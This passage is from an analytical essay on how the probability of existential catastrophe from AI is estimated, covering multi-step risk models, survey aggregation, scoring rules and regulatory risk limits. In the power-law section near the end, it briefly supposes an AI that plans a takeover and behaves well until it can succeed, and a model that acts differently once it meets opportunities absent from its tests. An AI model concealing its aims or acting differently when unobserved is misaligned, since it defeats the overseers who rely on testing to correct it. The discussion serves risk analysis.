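Cappelen and colleagues use this arithmetic to argue that the risk is at least 5%. Even someone who is 80% confident that AI will never become extremely powerful can keep the total below 5% only by being more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would succeed if it did. They see serious obstacles to every survival story. AI has improved steadily with more computing power, and competing countries and companies have reasons to break or avoid a ban. Powerful AI might also come into conflict with people over resources or over their attempts to control it.

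The objection to oversight is that safety methods depend on fallible people and equipment, and must keep working for a very long time, which in the paper is a few thousand years. If oversight has a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one disastrous failure is about 5% over 50 years but 63% over a thousand. Much of the pessimism about oversight therefore comes from the choice of such a long period, and someone who shares that pessimism could still expect oversight to work throughout this century.

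The yearly risk might also fall as AI helps make AI safer. If it started at 0.1% and halved every decade, the total risk over all future time would be only about 2%. The paper responds that there will sometimes be periods when new abilities have arrived before the methods that make them safe, and that a few of these periods could be enough. Nobody knows how dangerous they would be.

Starting from survival shifts the burden of argument to the sceptic, who can no longer simply call the disaster speculative and has to say which of the four ways will save humanity and why. The calculation is the same kind as Carlsmith's, since the opposite of each of his premises is also a way to survive. However, the results are not directly comparable, because Cappelen and colleagues consider a much longer period and define disaster in their own way. They include a future in which few people are left, or in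 which people can no longer make meaningful choices, but exclude one in which AI rules while leaving people a good deal of personal freedom.

### When safeguards fail together

Four layers of safety are much less reassuring if the same thing can defeat several of them. Suppose there is an even chance that the great powers end up in an unrestrained race to build AI. In a race, each layer fails 80% of the time, and without one, each fails 20% of the time. Averaged over both cases, every layer still fails half the time. But the chance that all four fail is

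0.5 × 0.8^4 + 0.5 × 0.2^4 = 20.6%

This is more than three times the 6.25% for independent layers, although each layer is as reliable on its own as before. The chance that all of them fail would be 50% if they always failed together, and zero if at least one always worked. The failure rates of the separate layers are therefore consistent with any overall failure rate from 0 to 50%.

The survival-story method can handle such cases, because it uses each layer's chance of failing given that the previous ones have failed. The first layer fails 50% of the time. Its failure is a sign that there is a race, so the estimate for the second should rise to 68%. The estimates for the third and fourth should be about 76% and 79%, and the product of the four is again 20.6%. But a person who considers each layer separately, and finds each about as likely to work as not, will probably estimate 50% for all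 four.

Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that their objections to alignment and oversight overlap. AI systems in conflict with people would be less friendly and harder to control. A forecaster who concludes that alignment has failed should therefore lower their confidence in oversight too.

Dependence can also work in humanity's favour, because the failure of one safeguard may strengthen another. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system in 2030 could destroy a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the first system had destroyed the city, people might have banned further research. No single failure rate for "cultural plateau" can describe this, because the chance of a ban depends on how, and how visibly, the other safeguards fail.

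### Does uncertainty about each step change the total?

Most people who say 40% for one of Carlsmith's premises would admit that 20% or 60% might be just as reasonable. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker, Bates argues that this uncertainty makes a low overall risk more likely than the usual calculation suggests. Bates, whose background is in health economics, asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk about six steps similar to Carlsmith's, on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already existed.

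| Step (each assumes those above it) | All 42 | 14 self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI receives inputs that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
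| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |

The experts and the whole group gave similar answers except on whether a dangerous system could then disempower nearly everyone. When Bates asked for the overall probability directly, the averages were 23.2% for the whole group and 39.1% for the experts, both higher than the products of the step probabilities.

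Bates drew one person's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied these answers instead of the averages, and repeated this 5,000 times. More than half of the results were below 3%, and the typical result, measured by a kind of geometric mean, was 1.6%. About one in twenty was 50% or more.

Low results are so common because a high answer cannot make up for a low one. If four steps have a probability of 60% and a fifth has 10%, the product is about 1.3%, even if the sixth step is certain. Each run combines six answers, so it has six chances to include a very low one.

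Bates took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why humanity has found no sign of alien civilisations. Suppose the galaxy is equally likely to contain a million other civilisations or none. The average is half a million, but finding none would be no surprise. The paper's question depends on the probability that there are none, which can't be read from the average.

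Someone who wants the probability of a catastrophe, however, needs the average. If the uncertainties about the steps are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages. Making the estimates more uncertain without changing their averages therefore produces many very low results and a few very high ones, but leaves the average result unchanged. The arithmetic mean of Bates's 5,000 results was about 9.6%, six times the headline figure.

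### Two ways to average

The choice between 1.6% and 9.6% depends mostly on how to combine probabilities, which is easier to see with two estimates. If one analysis gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and another gives 10%, then

Arithmetic mean: (0.1% + 10%) / 2 = 5.05%

Geometric mean: √(0.001 × 0.1) = 0.01 = 1%

The arithmetic mean is right for someone who thinks that one of the two analyses is correct but has no idea which. If there were 1,000 worlds, half with a 0.1% risk and half with a 10% risk, the catastrophe would happen on average in 0.5 of the first 500 and 50 of the others. The total is 50.5 out of 1,000, or 5.05%, so anyone who bet as if the chance were 1% would lose money in the long run.

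Taking the geometric mean assumes that both figures are rough estimates of the same quantity, and puts the answer halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. This is more defensible when pooling the opinions of several people who have each considered the whole question and may have erred in either direction. The plain geometric mean gives a 1% chance of catastrophe, but applied to the chances of survival, 99.9% and 90%, it gives 94.8%, and the two results do not add up to 100%. The usual version avoids this by averaging odds instead of probabilities, which gives a 1.04% chance of catastrophe. On large sets of questions whose answers are now known, averaging odds in this way has often scored better than averaging probabilities. Those questions were mostly about ordinary events, so the results are only indirect evidence about extinction.

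A geometric mean also gives great influence to estimates close to zero. Adding a third estimate of one in a billion would lower the arithmetic mean from 5.05% to 3.4%, and the geometric mean from 1% to 0.005%. Bates had to replace answers of 0% and 100% with 1% and 99%, because a single zero would have made the whole average zero.

Another objection is that the simulation draws each step from a different person, even though people who are optimistic about one step tend to be optimistic about others. Suppose that one respondent gives 50% for each of six steps and another gives 95%. Multiplying each person's answers gives totals of 1.6% and 73.5%, with an arithmetic mean of 37.5%. If a computer chooses between their answers at random for each step, the average total falls to 14.5%, because most runs combine answers that neither person would have given together. This mixing is part of the reason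 the headline figure is low. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers instead, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to 2.3% and the arithmetic mean from 9.6% to 17.3%.

Bates has a stronger case for recommending research into whether we live in a high-risk or low-risk world. A government that gives equal weight to 0.1% and 10% should act for now as if the risk were 5.05%. If a study could determine which figure was right, it might save a lot of unnecessary expense if the risk was 0.1%, or justify drastic measures if it was 10%. A spread of results shows how much such a study would be worth, which a single average doesn't.

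### Fault trees and models of misuse

Since the 1960s, engineers have calculated the risk of rare accidents from their causes, often with a fault tree. They put the accident at the top and work down to the failures that could produce it. If several failures must happen together, they multiply the probabilities, as in Carlsmith's calculation. If any one failure is enough, they calculate the chance that at least one occurs.

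Suppose a hospital loses power if the mains and its backup generator both fail. In a given year, the mains have a 10% chance of failing for a long time. The generator doesn't work when needed if its motor won't start (4%) or it has no fuel (1%). If these are independent, then

Generator fails: 1 − 0.96 × 0.99 ≈ 5%

Hospital loses power: 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%

But if the generator and the mains connection are both in the basement, a flood can disable them together. A yearly flood risk of 0.5% would double the hospital's risk. In 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was looking for air leaks with a candle and set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire disabled several safety systems that were meant to back each other up, because their cables ran close together. Operators cooled the reactor by improvising.

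The hospital can estimate its risks from maintenance records, but nobody has records of AI systems disempowering humanity. There is more data on misuse of AI, because criminals attack computers every day and researchers can test whether AI makes people better at some of the steps in an attack. In December 2025 the French nonprofit SaferAI published nine models of cyberattacks that use AI. Each model divides an attack into stages taken from a widely used catalogue of hackers' methods. It then estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage a successful attack causes.

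With invented numbers, 100 groups that each launch five attacks a year, succeed 10% of the time and cause $2 million of damage per success would cause $100 million of damage a year:

100 × 5 × 0.10 × $2 million = $100 million

If AI raised each of the four factors by half, the damage would rise about fivefold, to $506 million. Analysts can therefore use a model like this to find a large change that would be hard to see in any single factor.

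To estimate these changes, SaferAI used AI models' scores on tests of hacking skill and asked experts what the scores implied for real attacks. It also had language models play the part of experts. The scores are measured, but the connection between a score and a successful attack on a defended company is still mostly judgement.

Models of biological misuse have the same weakness. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in biology and biosecurity for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems, and fell to 0.4% if governments and companies also introduced certain safeguards. Most of the experts had not expected AI to reach that level before 2030, but tests soon indicated that a model had already done so.

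A measurement had thus settled one step and raised the forecast from 0.3% to 1.5%. But whether the 1.5% was right depended on what happens between a good test score and an epidemic. For example, someone who predicted the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial from AI's scores on written tests could have greatly overestimated how much AI helped novices.

Such data are most useful for estimating changes. If AI makes one necessary step 1.4 times as likely and affects nothing else, it makes the outcome 1.4 times as likely, even if nobody knows the probabilities of the other steps. A government could use this to decide which safeguards to strengthen, but it still could not tell whether the outcome's probability had risen from 0.1% to 0.14% or from 10% to 14%.

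### Missing pathways and too many steps

Carlsmith's 5% covers only one pathway. According to a comment on the forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit all six premises. Even that total excludes existential catastrophes in which AI does what its owners want, such as a tyranny that nobody can remove.

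Bates's survey shows how a missing pathway can make a total look reassuring. Respondents estimated a 37.5% chance that someone would deliberately give AGI a catastrophic task. The calculation leaves this out because it covers AI that escapes control, so a reader who sees only the 18.7% total might assume that the other 81.3% consists of safe outcomes.

The estimated risk will be too low if it omits a pathway to disaster and too high if it omits a safeguard. If humanity has a fifth way to survive that works 20% of the time when the other four fail, the 6.25% risk falls to 5%. Cappelen and colleagues consider several unusual candidates, including rival AI systems keeping each other in check. They count most of these as special cases of alignment or oversight, and leave readers to add a general category for other survival stories.

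The number of steps can also bias the result. People are reluctant to call anything speculative almost certain, so they might never go above 90% for a single step. The product of such estimates cannot exceed about 59% with five steps, 35% with ten, or 12% with twenty. An analyst could lower the estimated risk by describing the same events in more detail. The estimate for each step should rise as the steps become smaller, but people may not raise it enough.

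If survival requires several successes, the same reluctance makes the risk look larger. Suppose people must learn to align AI, persuade every developer to use the method and keep it working permanently. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all three succeed is about 51%. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland makes a related argument that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to think about avoiding a catastrophe, when they should think about reaching a state in which one is extremely unlikely. He suspects that this has lowered the risk estimates of both Carlsmith and his reviewers.

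The better description depends on what happens if people do nothing unusual. If any one of many responses could prevent a disaster, it is better to list the steps required for the disaster. If a single reckless developer could cause it at any time, it is better to list what is required for survival. Which of these situations we are in is one of the main things people disagree about, so the choice of model can determine much of the answer before anyone estimates a probability.

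In the discussion of his draft, Carlsmith accepts that dividing a claim into many steps can mislead, but points out that leaving it whole can hide how many things have to happen. He added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises, and in both positive and negative forms. Comparing the versions is a useful check on consistency, because a person whose total changes a lot between them has inconsistent beliefs about the steps, but a stable total doesn't show that the estimate is accurate.

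### Where the information environment fits in

Most of these models are about an AI takeover or an attack, and very few include damage to the information environment as a separate pathway. Cappelen and colleagues mention a rise in misinformation only among the "less dramatic risks" that safety researchers should work on if AI never becomes extremely powerful. Carlsmith describes spreading confusion and mistrust as one of many ways an AI system might weaken institutions and gain power.

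One practical reason is that an attack has a beginning, an end and stages in a fairly fixed order, so an analyst can ask how often attackers get from one stage to the next. But distrust builds up over years, can be both a cause and an effect of political conflict, and sometimes declines. A chain of yes-or-no events cannot represent such an accumulative risk well. It is also unclear what event would go at the top of the fault tree, because there is no agreed sign that a society has permanently lost the ability to correct its errors.

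Which catastrophes get modeled also depends on who builds the models and what records exist. Takeover is a main concern of alignment researchers, and security companies have long kept records of attacks and losses. There is no comparable record of how much worse a society handled a crisis because its citizens believed something false.

Leaving out a step for false information need not make the totals wrong if forecasters allow for it when they estimate the other steps. Carlsmith's calculation has no premise about the information environment, but people's ability to recognise and correct a problem affects the 40% chance that power-seeking grows into permanent disempowerment. If a worse information environment raised that figure to 50%, the total would rise from 5.1% to 6.4%.

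Widespread false information could do more damage to the four ways to survive. Governments will not ban dangerous research unless enough people accept that it is dangerous, and overseers cannot disable a system if they have been persuaded that the warnings about it are fake. False information could therefore make both safeguards fail at once, as the race does in the earlier example. A forecaster who estimated them separately, assuming a well-informed society, would then get a total that is too low. Modellers could check for this by asking for each estimate twice, once for a society that still corrects its errors quickly and once for a society that has become much worse at it.

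## Can anyone tell whether such an estimate is right?

A model can be consistent at every step and still give the wrong total, so anyone who has to act on an estimate needs some other way to check it. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think no such check exists. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by counting similar past events, by calculating from a theory, or by relying on personal judgement backed by a good record. They argue that all three fail for existential risk from AI.

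Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and they don't object to forecasts of extinction as an academic exercise. They argue that a government must justify restricting what people may do, and that a forecaster's hunch alone is not enough justification. *Why They Disagree* (2025) lists among critics' views the broader claim that a probability is valid only if the event has happened before and its mechanism is known. That standard would have invalidated any estimate of whether the first Moon landing would succeed.

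They republished the essay on their site, AI as Normal Technology, in October 2026. In a new preface, they say they aren't accusing forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and that Narayanan himself advises the LEAP panel. They want policymakers to understand that, unlike almost all the other forecasts they are given, these numbers do not come from a validated method. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, adds that most people who hear "10%" from the head of an alignment team will take it for an expert's measurement. He thinks researchers should describe the danger without giving a number.

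### Which past events count?

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. This works because next year's accidents will have much the same causes as last year's. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, meaning sets of comparable cases. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

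The choice of reference class can greatly change the estimate. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events that have not happened yet, gives the next case a probability of 1 / (n + 2), where n is the number of cases so far. Someone who lists 100 major technologies, none of which ended humanity, gets about 1% for the next one. Listing 1,000 gives about 0.1%, and no fact about AI determines which list to use.

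UnHerd (2026) finds it reassuring that humanity has survived plagues, ice ages and volcanoes. That record does suggest that the risk from natural causes is low. If they had a 1 in 100,000 chance of wiping us out each year, our species would have had only about a 5% chance of surviving the 300,000 years it has existed. But the record is weak evidence about the risk from new technology, because for nearly all of that time nobody had any technology more dangerous than fire. A more worried person could point to the Neanderthals, who disappeared within a few thousand years of modern humans' arrival in Europe.

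Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the difference is a matter of degree, since an analyst always needs some judgement to pick a reference class. They cite Philip Tetlock's example of a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent but resembled other failed negotiations and broken treaties. An employee of the forecasting website Metaculus used this concession in a reply. Nuclear escalation has hardly any precedents either, yet governments have to think about how likely it is. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their estimate had risen to 70% by 11 February, when some newspapers were still explaining why Russia would not invade, and the invasion began on 24 February.

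This is a good argument that forecasting doesn't need a long list of identical cases. It helps much less with extinction, because invasions of neighbouring countries have many precedents, and in this case satellites could photograph the troops.

The employee also argued that numbers make people's beliefs easier to compare and examine, and one of the reply's own examples shows this better than its author intended. It describes a person who thinks AI has a one in a million chance of causing extinction, gives a 1% chance to a major AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the extinction figure to one in a thousand if the attack happened. Those beliefs contradict each other. The attack alone contributes

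0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000, which is already ten times the person's total. Nobody could have found this mistake if the person had said "very unlikely" each time. Of course, someone can remove every such contradiction and still be wrong about AI.

### Calculation without precedents

A good theory can make up for a lack of precedents. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how much rarer large ones are. Nuclear tests help them estimate how much dust an impact would throw up.

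Physicists have settled a question about extinction this way. In 1942, scientists on what became the Manhattan Project wondered whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recounts how Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reactions could release it. The first test went ahead three years later.

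Twelve years after that calculation, another one failed. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the 6 its designers expected. They had calculated correctly for the reactions they included, but more than half of the lithium in the fuel was of a type that they had assumed would contribute almost nothing, and it contributed a great deal.

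The possibility of such a mistake sets a limit on how reassuring any calculation can be. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but one calculation in a thousand has a serious flaw, and when it does, the disaster has a 1% chance of happening. The overall chance is then at least

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the calculated figure. And the theory cannot supply the one in a thousand, because that depends on how often theories of this kind are wrong.

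For AI, researchers do not have even a flawed calculation. They know that more computing power has made systems more capable, but they have no equation that predicts whether a system will resist shutdown or whether a government will ban it. The step-by-step models only break one judgement into several.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that this is normal. Risk managers often have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities drawn from experts' qualitative judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. The paper compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching in the cold. Those engineers also lacked large statistical trials, but they had damaged seals from earlier flights and knew how cold affects rubber. The comparison shows that governments sometimes have to act on rough probabilities, though AI forecasters have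 much less evidence than those engineers did.

### Scoring forecasts of rare events

A long record of accurate forecasts might be a reason to trust an estimate even if the forecaster can't explain it. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if the event does not happen | Score if it happens |
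|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998001 |

Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance and a second gives it 0.1%. If the disaster doesn't happen, the second forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.000099. On a dry day, the gap between forecasters who gave rain a 30% and a 31% chance is about 60 times as large. When scores are averaged across questions, a trivial difference about the weather can therefore outweigh a tenfold disagreement about a disaster.

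Repeated trials, where they are possible, can show whether an estimate is right. Before the Challenger accident, some NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers typically said about 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two would have been about one in a million.

Human extinction can happen only once, and surviving one period is weak evidence about the risk. If someone thinks the true risk over the next ten years is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, and everyone is still alive at the end, the probability they should give the 10% hypothesis falls only from 50% to about 47%. People who give low figures can therefore look slightly more accurate with each year of survival, but if extinction happens, nobody will be left to credit those who predicted it.

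Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1% and so greatly overestimates the rarest events. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before we could be 95% sure that the better one had the better score under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under the squared rule.

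Those totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and one may get easier ones. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under either rule, and only about 1,000 if all of them concerned events with a probability below 1%. Forecasters could build a record like that for rare events such as large earthquakes or coups. But more questions about coups won't show whether skill at forecasting them carries over to superintelligence.

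The essay also suggests that scoring rules push estimates up. Under the logarithmic rule, someone who gives a probability of zero to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so a cautious forecaster might report the top of their range. But a footnote in the essay says the rule rewards them for reporting the average of the range. For someone who finds 0.1% and 10% equally plausible, that is 5.05%, the same figure they should use to place a bet. So the rule may produce estimates that sound high without making anyone exaggerate.

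Tetlock knew about these difficulties before he helped run the 2022 persuasion tournament. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes tournaments as "misaligned" with the aim of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback is slow and good stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find. The organisers therefore rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts. In an earlier test on the effects of COVID-19 policies, this method had worked as well as ordinary scoring. Its weakness for extinction is that people who share a mistaken belief will predict each other very well.

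### The forecasters' record so far

The tournament also included short-term questions, and the answers to 38 of its 172 questions are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups underestimated AI.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
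| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

They did not underestimate technological progress in general. For instance, they expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Yet the typical participant did no better than simple formulas that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

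Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that anyone who trusts such figures at all should trust the superforecasters more than the AI experts, a view Carissa Véliz shares. The results since then do not support this for AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each kind of expertise. It cites an analysis of 95 older predictions about when human-level AI would arrive, in which experts' predictions looked no different from laypeople's or from predictions that had already failed.

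The superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress give them a reason to reconsider their lowest risk estimates, particularly for 2030 and 2050. These mistakes do not imply that they should now be as worried as the experts, since the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study already expected very capable AI by 2100 and still thought an existential catastrophe unlikely.

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether people whose short-term forecasts had been more accurate gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. It found no significant correlation for any of the risks it examined. But the test used only 38 questions, several of them about events that almost everyone rightly thought unlikely, so it could easily have missed a weak correlation. More results will be available in 2030.

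AI forecasters already match the best humans on ordinary questions, and they could build a track record much faster because they can answer thousands of questions a day. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that forecasting scores only rank forecasters against each other on a particular set of questions. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook gets its forecasts from such systems, and their success on everyday questions doesn't show that its estimates of the chance of a billion deaths are right.

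### From small losses to large ones

That project hopes to learn about large disasters from small ones. Many kinds of disaster roughly follow a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in deaths makes them rarer by the same factor:

Frequency of disasters with at least x deaths = F × (x / 1,000)^(−a)

Here *F* is the frequency of disasters with at least 1,000 deaths, and *a* describes how quickly larger disasters become rarer. Suppose AI causes one disaster of at least 1,000 deaths per decade. A disaster that killed all 8.2 billion people would be 8.2 million times as large as one that killed 1,000.

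| a | Disasters with ten times the deaths are | Implied chance of extinction per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as rare | 1 in 2,900 |
| 1 | 10 times as rare | 1 in 8.2 million |
| 1.5 | 32 times as rare | 1 in 23 billion |

All three rows fit the same number of disasters with 1,000 deaths. To tell them apart, researchers would have to count disasters with 10,000 deaths or more, which would happen about once every 30, 100 or 300 years, depending on the row, and AI would have changed completely by then.

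Even plentiful data do not help much when an estimate extends far beyond them. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal took a power law that researchers had fitted to more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and extended it to the whole of humanity. This gave a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years, which he advises readers not to take very seriously. The death tolls in the data span a factor of about a thousand, and the line has to continue for another factor of ten million to reach extinction. If it bends down very slightly, the probability could be a thousand times lower. The slope also changed a lot over the period of the attacks.

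A new mechanism can make large events much more common than the line suggests. An analyst in early 1945 could have listed the size of every bomb dropped so far in the war. The largest, the British Grand Slam, had the force of about 6.5 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb, a few months later, had the force of about 15,000 tons. The analyst could not have predicted this from the list, because none of the earlier bombs used nuclear fission.

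Takeover by AI might be another such mechanism. A system that planned to seize power would have reason to behave well until it could succeed, so it might cause no small accidents. Small accidents could also make large ones less likely by frightening governments into action. In either case, the risk of large losses would not simply rise in proportion to the number of small ones.

The method is more promising when small and large failures have the same cause. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) scores how close an AI model came to failing each task, and uses the worst scores on a few tasks to forecast the worst score on many. The researchers then train the model so that these forecasts become more accurate. A company could use this method before releasing a model to millions of customers, but the company would learn little about a model that behaves differently once it has an opportunity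 it never had in the tests.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

Someone who can't choose between 0.1% and 10% could report the whole range. Philosophers call this an imprecise credence. Its main advantage is that the person reporting it doesn't have to claim knowledge that nobody has.

*Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) shows how a precise prediction can depend on a single starting assumption, using an argument about how many people will ever live. If your place in the order of all human births is equally likely to be anywhere, you have a 95% chance of not being among the first 5%. Humanity's total would then be at most 20 times the roughly 117 billion people born so far, or 2.3 trillion. This limit comes from almost no information. The paper replaces the single starting assumption with a large set of them, some of which allow far more people than others. No upper limit holds for the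 whole set, so the prediction no longer follows.

Geoffrey Irving, who has compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, instead moved from a range to a single number. According to the Ukrainian news site Glavred, he told the Express that he used to say 10 to 90% because he didn't feel able to be more exact, but later decided that the honest thing was to take the middle.

A single number makes decisions easier, but "50%" sounds like a considered judgement that the two outcomes are equally likely, while "10 to 90%" shows that he considers the matter open. The midpoint also depends entirely on the two ends of the range, so someone who started from 1 to 50% would have reported about 25%.

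Ranges have drawbacks too. Their ends are as hard to justify as a single number, and new evidence may not narrow them. Suppose researchers find evidence that is ten times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The lower end of a range from 0.1 to 10% rises to about 1% and the upper end to 53%, which makes the range much wider in percentage points. A person who starts with a range of 0 to 100% will keep that range whatever the evidence. And if a ban on superintelligence is justified at one end of a range but not the other, a government still has to decide whether to impose it.

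### Ignorance is not reassurance

Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk". A reader asked in the comments under their essay whether uncertainty also undermines that claim. Knowing that a restriction would raise the risk requires comparing the risk with and without it, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue earlier in the essay that nobody can estimate either.

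They could answer that the direction of a change is often easier to know than its size. A doctor can be sure that smoking is bad for a patient without knowing the patient's chance of cancer. That is fair, but people who want a pause can say the same. Both sides then have to show what restrictions do, and they can't do that by distrusting p(doom).

Ignorance doesn't support a moderate figure such as 5% either. titotal imagines a man called Ed who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and is asked how likely a huge eruption at Yellowstone is in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that there won't be one, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Ed's answer is about 700 times too high because most of the disasters one can think of are very unlikely. Nobody can correct Irving's estimate or the least worried superforecaster's the way geologists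 can correct Ed's.

The dispute is therefore partly about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on those who would limit people's freedom, and for this reason their essay leaves aside the ways in which forecasters might underestimate the risk. But Véliz, who is critical of doom forecasts, notes in The Irish Times that the people who carry most of the risk don't make the decisions. In medicine, the burden falls on the company, which has to show that a drug is safe before selling it. AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* likewise rejects treating "speculative" risks as a separate, low-priority category. Which rule should apply to AI is a political question that a better forecast would not settle.

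### Comparing AI with risks that governments already limit

A policymaker who can't find out the exact risk might only need to know whether it is above some limit. In guidance first written for nuclear power stations, Britain's safety regulator treats a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death as the most an industry may impose on a member of the public. It considers a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000,000 broadly acceptable, and expects companies to reduce any risk in between as far as is reasonably practicable.

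Hubinger's 10% within a decade is about 1 in 100 a year if the risk is spread evenly, which is a hundred times the limit. Even if his estimate were 50 times too high, the risk would still be intolerable. The estimate from the tournament's AI experts is about four times the limit. The superforecasters' estimate is roughly half the limit, but still about 50 times the level that the regulator finds broadly acceptable. Even the superforecasters' estimate would therefore justify serious safety work, but only the two higher estimates would justify stopping.

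This approach would be hard to enforce. Aviation regulators require that a failure likely to destroy an airliner occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and manufacturers can support such a claim by testing each part. No AI company could support a claim about the risk of extinction in this way. A regulator who insisted on proof would in effect ban the technology, along with any medicines and other benefits it might bring, while one who accepted the company's own estimate would encourage it to produce a reassuring number by a method that nobody can check.

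Weighing costs against benefits has a similar attraction. Suppose a measure costs $1 trillion and would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, whatever that risk is. If each of 8.2 billion lives is worth $1 million, the measure pays for itself when the risk is above

$1 trillion / (0.1 × $8,200 trillion) ≈ 0.12%

People who put the probability at 1% and at 10% could then agree to it without settling their argument. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) takes this kind of approach, examining how much a society would be willing to pay to eliminate the risk rather than predicting the odds. The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses a simpler version in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He doesn't know how worried to be, but reasons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on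 average.

A problem with stakes this high is that almost any probability is enough to justify action. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell is supposed to be a reason to believe in God. Homeland Security News Wire warns that nearly any sacrifice becomes tolerable when weighed against extinction. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. But critics distrust those figures, so this answer will satisfy only people who already accept them.

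The calculation also assumes that the project will work. If it has a 55% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount, for example by speeding up AI research, the expected number of lives saved falls from 8.2 million to 820,000, and at even odds it falls to zero.

### Measures that help either way

Governments could choose several measures that make sense whatever the risk turns out to be, instead of calculating the benefit of one. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible. Better disease monitoring and backup systems for power grids are examples, because pandemics and blackouts also happen without AI. The reader who commented on their essay wanted the policies to be good enough if the risk is high, too.

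A hypothetical example shows why these requirements differ. Suppose extinction counts as a loss of 1,000. Modest measures cut the risk by a fifth, and their other benefits make up for any losses they cause. A long pause in AI development cuts the risk by four fifths but causes a loss of 50.

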